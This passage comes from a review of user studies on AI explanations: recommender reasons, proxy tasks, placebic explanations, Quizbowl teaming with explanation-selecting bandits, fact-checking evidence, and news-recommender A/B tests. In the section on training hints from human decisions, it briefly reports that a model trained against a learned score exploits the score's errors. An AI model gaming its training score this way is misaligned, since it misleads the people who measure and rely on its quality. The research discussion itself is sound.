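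In an earlier experiment with the same two algorithms, PEM scored higher on trust, but each participant saw only one recommendation. Zanon and colleagues think people need to see several explanations to notice repetition. All but one of their 55 participants were Brazilian, and their experiment measured only what participants thought of the explanations, not which films they went on to watch.

### Guessing the AI's answer and making the decision

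Guessing what a classifier will say is a proxy task, and people who do it well may not make better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this by running a proxy task and an actual decision task with the same materials. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, the question was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained itself in one of two ways:

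- **Examples** (the researchers call these inductive explanations) were four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar.
- **Ingredient lists** (deductive explanations) named the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

Both the examples and the list could expose a mistake. The examples showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce for a plate of churros with chocolate, and the list named avocado and bacon for a plate with apples and beets.

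In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its advice, and 65 saw its advice with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw examples in one half of the session and lists in the other.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
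| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct guesses about the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Mental demand (out of 5) | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Would rather use this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Actual task** | | |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the examples in the proxy task but the lists in the actual task, so the proxy task didn't predict which one users would prefer. It also showed no difference in performance, but in the actual task people caught many more of the AI's errors with the examples. Asking people which version they preferred in the actual task wouldn't have identified the more helpful one either, because most chose the lists.

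Overall, however, the lists were not much worse. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, the figures in the table work out to about 74% correct with examples and 73% with lists, and the difference was not significant. The advantage of examples would matter more with a less accurate AI, or when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. Explanations of both kinds together raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, an explanation effect of 6 points, but the comparison group had only 19 people.

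Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading it. Participants found that lists took more effort in the proxy task, so in the actual task they may have avoided that effort and trusted the AI. A smaller study offers some support. When 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the examples, as participants had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. The researchers also repeated both main experiments and got the same main results, but they still tested only one kind of decision and two kinds of explanation.

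In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested a type of explanation that had done well in earlier tests of people's understanding of a model. It gives a rule made of a few facts that determine the model's prediction regardless of the other facts. They had 300 people predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. On income, the AI's predictions improved people's accuracy, but adding the rules made no significant further difference. On reoffending, neither the predictions nor the rules made a significant difference. With 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

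Alufaisan and colleagues also compared five earlier studies. Explanations improved decisions in two of them, the study of meals and one of fake hotel reviews. Explanations made no difference or made decisions worse in the other three, which involved house prices, incomes, and the risks of reoffending or defaulting on a loan. One possible reason is that people can check an explanation of a photograph or a review by looking at it, while it's harder to check the explanation for a prediction that someone will default on a loan.

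### Reasons that carry no information

If people are as satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing as with a real one, their satisfaction can't be a good measure of usefulness. Researchers call such empty explanations "placebic", after "placebo". The idea comes from a 1970s psychology experiment in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn when hypothetical Americans should start claiming their state pension to get the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The third received useful ones, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later because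 the monthly payments will be larger. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without explanations.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People with useful explanations did clearly better than those with placebic ones. They also did better than people with no explanations, but that difference was significant only for the bonuses people earned for accuracy, not for the average error. Yet the placebic and useful groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Across individuals, satisfaction was almost uncorrelated with test errors (−0.07).

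Some other ratings did correlate with performance. People who thought the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their error and bonus on every case, so they may just have been reporting how well they did. Neither rating differed clearly between the useful explanations and the placebic ones.

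Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) also measured understanding separately from people's impressions. They gave 240 people causal graphs, diagrams with arrows showing what affects what, and a text explaining them. Half read a direct description, and half read a story containing the same facts. Everyone answered six questions with known answers. The study is only indirect evidence about AI explanations because the texts explained a causal model, not an AI's advice.

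Readers of the story felt more present in the situation than readers of the direct text (5.77 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale), but they did not trust the model more. They answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for the direct text. This difference was significant in one statistical analysis but not in the main one. The questions were too easy to show whether the story helped, since 77% of participants got all six right. The clearest gain, about 9 points, was on two questions about which variables to hold constant when measuring an effect.

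### Training explanations on human decisions

Another approach is to build a score from the decisions people make with explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a social media post. The explanations were hints about what to look for, such as neatly balanced emotions or informal language, and gave no verdict.

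The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who used hints from three leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers used these decisions to train a small model that takes a post and a hint and estimates how likely a person is to answer correctly, which is the learned score. They then trained an open-weight language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints with high learned scores.

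Finally, 1,277 people judged new posts. Some received the new hints, and others received hints from versions of Qwen that the researchers had trained for different goals. The table compares the learned score's predictions with what people did.

| What the hints were trained on | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Decisions by a language model playing the reader | 55.1% | 55.1% |
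| The model's own accuracy at the task | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Which hints people preferred | 51.4% | 54.3% |

People with no hints were right about 50% of the time, so the new hints helped. The learned score correctly ranked them as the best of the four sets, but the other three sets were too close together to test its ranking further. The score overestimated the new hints' lead over the next best set, predicting 16 points when the real lead was about 9. Such overestimates are common when a model trains against a score, because the model learns to exploit the score's errors as well as to do what the score is meant to measure.

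The score was less reliable for comparing individual hints. In 64% of comparisons between two hints for the same post, the higher-scoring hint had helped people more, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This rose to 72% when people's accuracy with the two hints differed by at least 25 points. People made only about four decisions with each hint, so many of the differences the score failed to predict were probably due to chance.

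The experiment also shows the weakness of two cheaper substitutes for measuring people's decisions. People preferred the hints trained on preferences to the original ones 62% of the time, but the preferred hints led to far fewer correct decisions than hints trained on human decisions. A language model playing the reader was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, compared with 51.3% for people. The model can probably recognise AI writing without much help, so its accuracy is a poor guide to whether a hint would help someone who can't.

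It is less clear why the new hints worked. When an AI had written the post, 81% of the new hints pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with under 40% for the other methods. The hints may have helped mainly by revealing the model's verdict. No group was shown the verdict outright, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of learning the verdict. The version of Qwen trained for its own accuracy classified 85.6% of posts correctly, so people who followed its verdict could have done much better than 63.7%. The groups also weren't all tested at the same time, which makes the comparison between them less reliable.

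Shu and colleagues repeated the process for guessing a politician's party from a speech, and accuracy rose from about 51% without hints to 62% with them. To do this, they had to collect another 11,615 human decisions and train a new score. Their method can predict usefulness to some extent, but it needs thousands of decisions from people doing the same task.

### How strong is the evidence against benchmarks?

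Most of these studies had plenty of participants but few explanation methods. In a test of whether higher-scoring methods help people more, each method is one data point. Colin and colleagues had six for each task. With six points, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a score that predicts help fairly well could appear useless. Buçinca and colleagues compared only two types of explanation, which is enough to show that a proxy task or a rating can mislead, but not how often.

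Researchers also tend to test methods that already look promising. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three methods after a pilot study because their heat maps were too noisy to be useful. Leaving out the worst methods makes any relationship between scores and usefulness harder to see. A benchmark might be good at ruling out bad explanations even if it can't rank the good ones.

Faithfulness probably matters more in some tasks than in others. When people predicted whether a classifier would label a photograph "husky" or "wolf", maps that ignored the classifier left them slightly worse off than no maps, while all six real methods had scores above 1. When people only judged whether a label was right, a map that ignored the classifier did as well as GradCAM. People need true information about a model to find out how it works, but to check a label they mainly need to see what is in the photograph.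 Even on the husky task, deletion scores did not show which of the real methods would help most.

Nearly all the participants were paid online workers or volunteers doing an unfamiliar task in a single short session. They had little time to learn when an explanation was worth reading, and little reason to care about the answer beyond a small payment.

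## Which explanations helped trivia players, and which players?

Trivia enthusiasts are closer to real users than most online workers, because they already know the task, do it by choice and want to win. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested explanations on Quizbowl players and novices, and found that the two groups benefited most from different explanations. In a later study, they let an algorithm choose which explanations each player saw. Both studies used computer teammates far weaker than today's language models, so we need newer work to tell which findings still hold.

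### How Quizbowl works

The clues in a Quizbowl question run from hard to easy. A question about Copernicus might open with the preface to one of his books and close with the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Players can interrupt at any word by pressing a buzzer. They gain ten points for a correct answer, lose five for a wrong one, and can't try the same question twice.

A player who stays silent scores nothing, so answering raises a player's expected score when the chance of being right is above one-third. At one-third, the expected gain (10 × 1/3) equals the expected loss (5 × 2/3). Waiting for easier clues improves the odds, but an opponent may answer first.

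These rules suit a test of explanations because a player with a computer teammate has to decide every few words whether to trust its current suggestion, with no time to look up the answer. Competition gives players a reason to use whatever help is on the screen. The game also has thousands of keen players, some of whom will try an unfamiliar interface for fun and a chance at a small prize.

The player and the computer also have to be good at different things, or working together wouldn't help. In 2019, computers were good at recognising quotations and stock phrases, such as the chemical term "phosphonium ylide", which in Quizbowl points to the chemist Georg Wittig. People were better at wordplay and at chaining facts together. A person could work out that an opera about an enchanted woodwind instrument is *The Magic Flute*, while a program that matched words would have trouble.

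### Highlights for experts, evidence for novices

Feng and Boyd-Graber commissioned 160 new questions so that no player could have seen them before. The players' computer teammate was essentially a search engine. It compared the words revealed so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, found the closest match, and gave the subject of that text as its guess. It updated the guess every four words.

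Because the program worked this way, its explanations were unusually faithful. The evidence was a snippet of the text that had produced the guess, and the highlights were the words shared by the question and that text. The study could therefore test whether explanations were useful without the usual doubt about whether they were faithful.

The researchers could turn three parts of the interface on or off: a list of guesses with scores, the evidence, and the highlights. This gave eight combinations, from the question alone to all three parts. The software picked a combination at random for each player on each question, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without each part.

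The researchers recruited 40 experts from an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The experts played against each other in real time, while the novices played alone. After dropping people who answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. More than half of the expert answers (1,120) came from seven people who answered all 160 questions.

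Some players are better than others, and some questions are easier. To separate these influences from the effect of the explanations, the researchers fitted a regression, in which the chance of a correct answer is a sum of separate contributions:

chance of a correct answer = baseline + player + question + combination shown + game conditions

The game conditions were how much of the question the player had seen before answering and, for experts, the number of active opponents and the accuracy of the best one. The researchers fitted the model separately for experts and novices. A positive number for a combination means that players did better with it than expected from their skill and the question's difficulty.

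For experts, highlights were the most helpful single explanation, and showing highlights and evidence together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Evidence helped novices most. Adding highlights to the evidence did not help them further, and guesses and evidence together helped them less than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber think novices may have had too much to take in. Highlights appear in the question itself, but to use the evidence, a player has to look away from a question that is still running. Experienced players probably know when they can do that safely.

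The regression compares answers given at the same point in a question, so it can miss harm from answering too soon. The researchers looked at timing separately. Without help, novices answered much later than experts. With explanations, they answered at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. They also interrupted early when the computer's guess was wrong, a form of over-reliance. Experts gave more correct answers early without becoming significantly more reckless. Highlights, which helped experts most, also sped up both groups the most.

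One snippet helped experts answer a question about an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The snippet described how Thoreau had refused to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war, and highlights marked the words it shared with the question. Three experts who saw this evidence correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. No expert without the evidence answered correctly until 72% had appeared.

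The other question was about a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed evidence that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by him. This fits the question exactly, but three experts rejected the guess and gave different answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the word "not" confused them. That is plausible, though three players are too few to confirm it.

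The Copernicus snippet also shows a problem with the design. The guesses were one of the parts that the researchers turned on and off, so some players saw evidence without guesses. But a snippet that names Copernicus reveals the guess anyway, so comparing evidence with a bare question doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. Comparing guesses plus evidence with guesses alone is cleaner, but the novices' 600 answers were spread over eight combinations, leaving only about 75 for each.

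The contrast between experts and novices may also reflect differences in how the two groups were tested. Only the experts had opponents, and the pressure of competition may change which explanations people can use. The novices answered only 20 questions each, so they had less time to learn when the computer was reliable.

### Letting an algorithm choose what to show

If different players need different help, an interface could adapt to each of them. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) built a version of the game that did this. They always showed the computer's best guess, so any difference between groups would come from the explanations. Their new guesser used BERT, an early language model from Google, and was about as accurate as the expert players.

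The interface had five parts that it could show or hide:

- **Alternatives** were the computer's top five guesses with confidence scores.
- **Evidence** was a set of the four old questions or texts most similar to the current question.
- **Question highlights** marked the words in the question that mattered most to the guess.
- **Evidence highlights** marked the same words in the evidence.
- **Autopilot** coloured the guess red when the computer would have buzzed and grey when it would have waited. It recommended buzzing when the top guess led the second by more than 0.05 in confidence.

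Some combinations make no sense, such as highlighting evidence that isn't shown, so the researchers allowed only five combinations of evidence and highlights. Alternatives and Autopilot could each be on or off, which made 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible displays.

#### Scoring speed and accuracy together

The 2019 study measured accuracy and timing separately. For the new study, the researchers combined them in a single score called expected wins, which weights each correct answer by how early it comes. The weights come from records of past games and reflect the chance of beating an opponent to the answer. A correct answer halfway through a question counts for 0.3, and one at the end counts for 0.05.

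This is a better target than accuracy alone, because a player who always waited for the last clue could reach high accuracy but would lose nearly every match.

#### How the selector learned

A program called the selector chose a display at the start of each question. It could learn how well a display worked only by trying it, and the player lost points whenever it tried a bad one. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines has to divide their plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a contextual bandit problem, the best choice can also depend on the situation, which here means the player and the question.

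Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the rule for choosing stories for Yahoo's front page. Applied to Quizbowl displays, it gives every display *a* a score and picks the highest:

score(*a*) = *x*ᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*ₐ⁻¹*x*)

*x* is a list of numbers that describes the current situation. In the Quizbowl study, it included the computer's confidence in its guesses, the player's accuracy and typical buzzing point so far, and the share of words highlighted. The reward was the player's expected-wins score on the question. The weights θ̂ₐ are the algorithm's current estimate of how each number in *x* affects the reward from display *a*, so the first term is the predicted reward.

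The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A*ₐ starts as the identity matrix and grows by *xx*ᵀ each time the algorithm uses display *a*. The bonus shrinks the more often the algorithm has tried the display in similar situations. The constant α controls how much the algorithm explores.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the situation never changes, so *x* is always 1, and α is 0.5. If a display has appeared *n* times, its prediction is its total reward divided by *n* + 1, and its bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of *n* + 1.

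| Display | Times shown | Total reward | Predicted reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 24 | 4.50 | 4.50/25 = 0.18 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Evidence | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48/4 = 0.12 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | **0.37** |

The algorithm picks evidence, even though highlights have done better so far, because three trials give little information. If evidence kept earning 0.16 per question, its score would drop below 0.28 after 14 trials, and the algorithm would switch back to highlights.

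A bandit needs a lot of data, but Quizbowl provides little. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on records of more than 33 million visits to Yahoo's page, where it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context. A Quizbowl expert who answers 144 questions sees each of 20 displays only about seven times on average. The algorithm can apply some of what it learns from one question to similar ones, but it still has to learn quickly.

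#### Results

The researchers ran two experiments. In one, 20 crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone. In the other, 20 experts played a live tournament of 144 new questions over six rounds. The experts played in three rooms, grouped by skill, and after each round the best 20% in a room moved up and the worst 20% moved down.

Players saw the selector's choices, all the explanations, a random display for each question, or only the Autopilot hint. Some crowdworkers saw the guess with no explanation. The researchers also calculated what the computer would have scored alone by following its own Autopilot.

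Among the experts, the group with the selector scored highest, ahead of the groups that saw everything, a random display or only Autopilot, and ahead of the computer alone. Showing everything was a demanding comparison because that display had raised accuracy the most in 2019. The selector group's lead over the random-display group suggests that the choice of explanations helped, not just the variety.

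The selector helped the crowdworkers less. Those who saw only the guess scored much lower than the computer alone. Those with the selector scored only slightly higher than those who saw everything and roughly matched the computer, a result they could have achieved by buzzing whenever the guess turned red and typing it in.

In both experiments, people who had only the Autopilot hint scored below the computer alone, so they can't have followed it consistently. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that players used their own judgement, which helped the experts who had the selector but lowered the scores of people who had only the hint.

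The experts' selector gradually came to show question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives. This matches the 2019 ranking, which the selector had no access to, and is probably the best evidence that the earlier result for experts wasn't a fluke. The selector showed alternatives most often at first, perhaps because they are the easiest to read, and took about 60 questions to change. The crowdworkers played only 60 questions, so their selectors may not have had time to learn much.

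These results come from very few people. If the groups were equal in size, each had about four crowdworkers or five experts, so one unusually strong player could have noticeably raised a group's average. Feng and Boyd-Graber also note that the experts' lead over the group that saw everything grew during the tournament, which they link to the selector's learning. But they plotted running totals, and a constant advantage on each question would also widen the gap.

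The study also had no group of experts who saw the guess without explanations. The researchers had promised their recruits an interface with explanations, and they argue that the 2019 study already covered this comparison. But that study covered it only partly, because it used a different guesser and didn't always show the guesses. So we know that well-chosen explanations helped experts more than a full screen of them, but not how much either helped compared with the guess alone. Crowdworkers did have a group that saw the guess without explanations, and explanations clearly raised their scores, though some of that gain may come from Autopilot, which shows players when to trust the guess but not why.

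#### When is it worth choosing?

Later work on a similar selector had mixed results. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 50 people each answer 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Their program learned when to show each person an answer from a 2022-era OpenAI model and when to let them work alone. By the last ten questions, people with the program did better than people with no help, but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer.

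This seems to be because most participants generally did better with the model's answers, so hiding them had little benefit. The program did learn to hide the model's answers in mathematics, its weak subject, from some people who were good at mathematics themselves.

In a second experiment, 30 people identified animals in pictures with no help, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had degraded the images so that each kind of support failed on some animals. One version of the program predicted the value of each kind of support from the most similar earlier cases. Here it clearly beat every fixed choice of support, and it did better than the version that used LinUCB.

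Learned selection therefore helps when the best support changes from case to case, as the image experiment guaranteed it would. However, Bhatt and colleagues mostly chose whether to show advice rather than which explanation to show with it. Hiding advice is less useful when the model is strong, but people might still need different explanations to catch its remaining mistakes.

### Experts with language-model teammates

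Quizbowl researchers have since run tournaments with language models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 experienced players in nine teams, who chose their AI teammates from 16 systems built for an open competition. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much stronger than the 2022 guesser but are well behind current models. The systems answered 30% to 80% of the questions correctly, partly because the writers had tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI.

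The main data come from bonus questions, which a team answers together without a race to answer first. In each of 1,440 cases, the team agreed on an answer without help, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's answer before seeing the AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
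| The better AI teammate, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they would have by always trusting the right AI. At least one of the three parties had the right answer 81.2% of the time, so the teams recognised nearly every right answer available to them. When none of the three had it at first, the teams still reached it in 5.5% of cases. The 2022 finding that experts could beat their computer teammate therefore holds with language models, at least those that often make mistakes.

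Expert teams still tended to keep a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it and the other AI had the right one. They did so in 20 of 31 such cases, which made up about half of their missed chances to adopt a right answer from an AI. Overall, teams that started out wrong had 998 of these chances and missed only 3.9% of them. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one even less often, in 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened.

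Teams of middling trivia skill, rather than the strongest teams, best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's advice. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak ones accepted bad advice. This fits the contrast between experts and novices in 2019, but it also shows that expertise can be a disadvantage when using the AI.

The explanations' contribution is harder to measure because every team saw them. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they changed their answers. In just over half of the relevant cases, teams followed two AIs that agreed. The table covers the other 307, leaving out cases where nobody had offered a right answer.

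| What the team relied on | Share of decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| Nothing clear (apparently random) | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An AI's confidence score | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Explanations did better than confidence scores, but the last row covers only about 11 decisions. The scores were also a poor guide when people and AI disagreed, since picking the more confident answer was right little more often than chance. In one game, an AI teammate interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

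Scores had been more useful in the earlier Quizbowl studies, where they all came from one program and players could compare them. The 2026 teams had to compare scores from two systems, and 90% from one may not mean the same as 90% from the other.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an AI was right and which predicted that a team would choose its answer. The best predictors of correctness were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy when used alone) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The features that predicted teams' choices were more superficial, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how many words it shared with other text (63%).

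Grounding in evidence, such as specific clues from the question, was the only feature of explanations that ranked near the top of both lists. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with a team's own answer, while another AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because it trusted that AI's citation more. Across the tournament, teams made 12% more of the appropriate switches when explanations cited clues. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so easier questions may have produced both better citations and better answers.

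This makes the 2019 result for highlights harder to apply today. The search engine chose its guesses by matching words, so shared words were a fair sign of how good the match was. But a language model can quote a clue from the question and then reason badly about it. Players drawn to familiar words will find such an explanation convincing whether or not the answer is right.

### Evidence that people can check

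The finding that novices benefited most from evidence has held up better. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers checked claims from fact-checking websites. For each of eight claims, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to open two passages of evidence. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group got neither.

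People named the evidence as the most useful source of information whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Those who had a written explanation used the evidence less, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. People who saw explanations did not accept more wrong verdicts than the control group did.

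Reports of usefulness are weaker evidence than a rise in correct decisions, because what people call useful doesn't always help them. The study's design also affected how people used the AI. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, and people read the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and asked people whether they would use the model's verdict or do more research. Quizbowl players don't have the option of reading everything, because someone else would buzz first.

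Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered hard factual questions with a list of links to outside websites as evidence. Participants clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time, but the links still made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when a linked page contradicted it. Others took the presence of links as a sign of quality, which would help less if the links were bad. Kim and colleagues had found theirs to be real, relevant and generally accurate.

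In the same experiment, adding a written explanation to the links raised people's agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, almost as high as when they saw only the answer. This resembles the result for novices, who gained less when guesses and evidence appeared together. A fluent explanation next to the evidence seems to undo much of the evidence's benefit, although explanations had no such effect in the study by Warren and colleagues. One difference is that their passages were a click away on the same page, where most people read them.

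### Wrong advice and people who can't overrule it

In the Quizbowl studies, novices had trouble telling good advice from bad, and a list of alternatives was the least useful explanation for experts. Two recent experiments with stronger models suggest that both problems persist. In each, ordinary online workers saw several possible answers with a short reason for each one.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that included checking facts and spotting deception. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence, hoping people would consider each answer on its merits.

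When the model's top answer was wrong but the correct answer was among the other candidates, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% of the time on a test about human values. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5% without help. But it rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong.

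The researchers did not randomly assign people in a way that would isolate the effect of the help, and they judged whether the model was right using a separate run rather than the answers people saw. Still, the drop from 36.7% to 20.6% is large, and a second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into smaller parts, produced a similar drop.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the top two answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident and human judgement should add the most. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it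 was wrong.

Similarly, the crowdworkers in the 2022 Quizbowl study matched the computer when they had help but did not beat it. The experts in both Quizbowl tournaments did beat it, and they could often check an answer against what they already knew. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from explanations. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues included a group that saw the candidate answers without the reasons, so the answers alone may have been enough to mislead people.

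## Did explanations change what news readers did?

In the main tests so far, explanations made little or no detectable difference to what people read. Several of these tests would have missed a modest effect, though, because they had few participants or because few readers ever saw an explanation. Researchers usually count how many stories people open, since a recommended story can't be marked right or wrong like a trivia answer. These counts are easy to collect inside a live service, but they mostly measure persuasion, only one of the seven aims an explanation can have.

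### What Blendle's readers asked for

Blendle's users received a daily selection of articles from many newspapers and magazines. An algorithm chose some of the articles to suit each reader, and editors chose a few "must-reads" for everyone. In 2017, ter Hoeve and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 541 users and got 120 replies. The questionnaire asked whether users would find it useful to know more about why Blendle had chosen an article for them, and 65 people answered yes, 24 somewhat and 26 no, while 5 didn't know.

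The questionnaire also showed possible designs, all printed on the card that introduces an article. There were five:

- one reason that the reader could check on the card, such as the topic
- one reason that was not on the card, such as the author
- several reasons of the first kind
- a mixture of both kinds
- a bar chart for the author, newspaper and topic

Each person rated three designs for transparency, trust, satisfaction and whether they gave enough information to decide what to read. The average ratings ran from 3.32 to 3.66 out of 5, and no design was significantly better than another after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Opinions varied the most on the bar chart, which had the highest average for trust and the lowest for satisfaction.

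About three-quarters of respondents therefore at least somewhat wanted reasons. This probably overstates the demand, because people who care about the question are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and saying yes doesn't commit them to anything. The examples were also unrelated to the respondents' own reading, so nobody judged a reason Blendle had given for a choice it made for them.

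### What they did when reasons appeared

The researchers then ran an A/B test on all of Blendle's users for 24 days. One group could see reasons for the articles in their selection, and the other could not. The main measure was the open rate, the number of articles people opened divided by the number of people who looked at their selection. Blendle sold single articles and refunded dissatisfied readers. The researchers did not count refunded articles.

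The open rate was 0.33% higher in the group with reasons, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.77). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four.

Only 9.8% of that group saw even one reason in 24 days. To keep the change to the design small, the researchers had put the reasons behind an "i" icon that users had to hover over. Of the users who opened an article, only 1.08% had looked at the reason for it in the two minutes before.

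An effect on so few people is hard to find in the average for the whole group:

effect on the whole group ≈ share who saw a reason × effect on those people

If seeing reasons made people open 5% more articles, the open rate of the whole group would rise by 0.098 × 5%, or about 0.5%. If people who hover over icons also open twice as many articles as everyone else, the rise would be about 0.9%.

The test was not precise enough to detect either figure. The published results imply a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the true change for the whole group could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2% to a rise of 2.7%. Dividing by 0.098 gives the range for people who saw a reason, from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a quarter. Reliably detecting a rise of 0.5% would have taken about 40 times as much data, or nearly three years of testing with the same number of users.

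The test shows that adding reasons behind an icon won't change Blendle's overall readership by more than a few percent, but not whether reasons persuade the people who read them. Comparing the 9.8% who looked at the reasons with the other group wouldn't help, since people who go looking for reasons probably read differently anyway.

The survey and the live test used different designs, so they don't show that readers asked for explanations and then ignored them. Survey respondents saw reasons printed on the card, and nobody tested those designs on the live service. Respondents were also asked whether reasons would be useful, not whether they would lead people to read more. In the live test, even readers who hovered to see a reason often learned nothing about personalisation, because the most common reason was the one for must-reads, which describes the article as one of the day's best stories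 whatever the reader's preferences.

### Faithful reasons and made-up ones

The reasons in the 2017 test came from rules of thumb. In *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018) replaced them with faithful ones and ran another live test.

Their method, called LISTEN, changes one feature of an article at a time, such as whether the reader follows its topic, and checks how much the whole ranking changes. It gives the feature with the largest effect on the ranking as the reason for the article's position. That may not be the feature that contributed most to the article's score. Suppose the score is 0.2*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.5*c*, where *a* and *b* can be anything from 0 to 1 but *c* is never below 0.6. An article with the maximum on all three features scores 1.0, and half of that comes from *c*. Lowering *c* to 0.6 still leaves a score of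 0.8, which is enough to stay in first place in the researchers' example. Lowering *b* to 0 leaves a score of 0.7, and the article drops to second. So *b* explains why the article came first, although *c* added more to its score.

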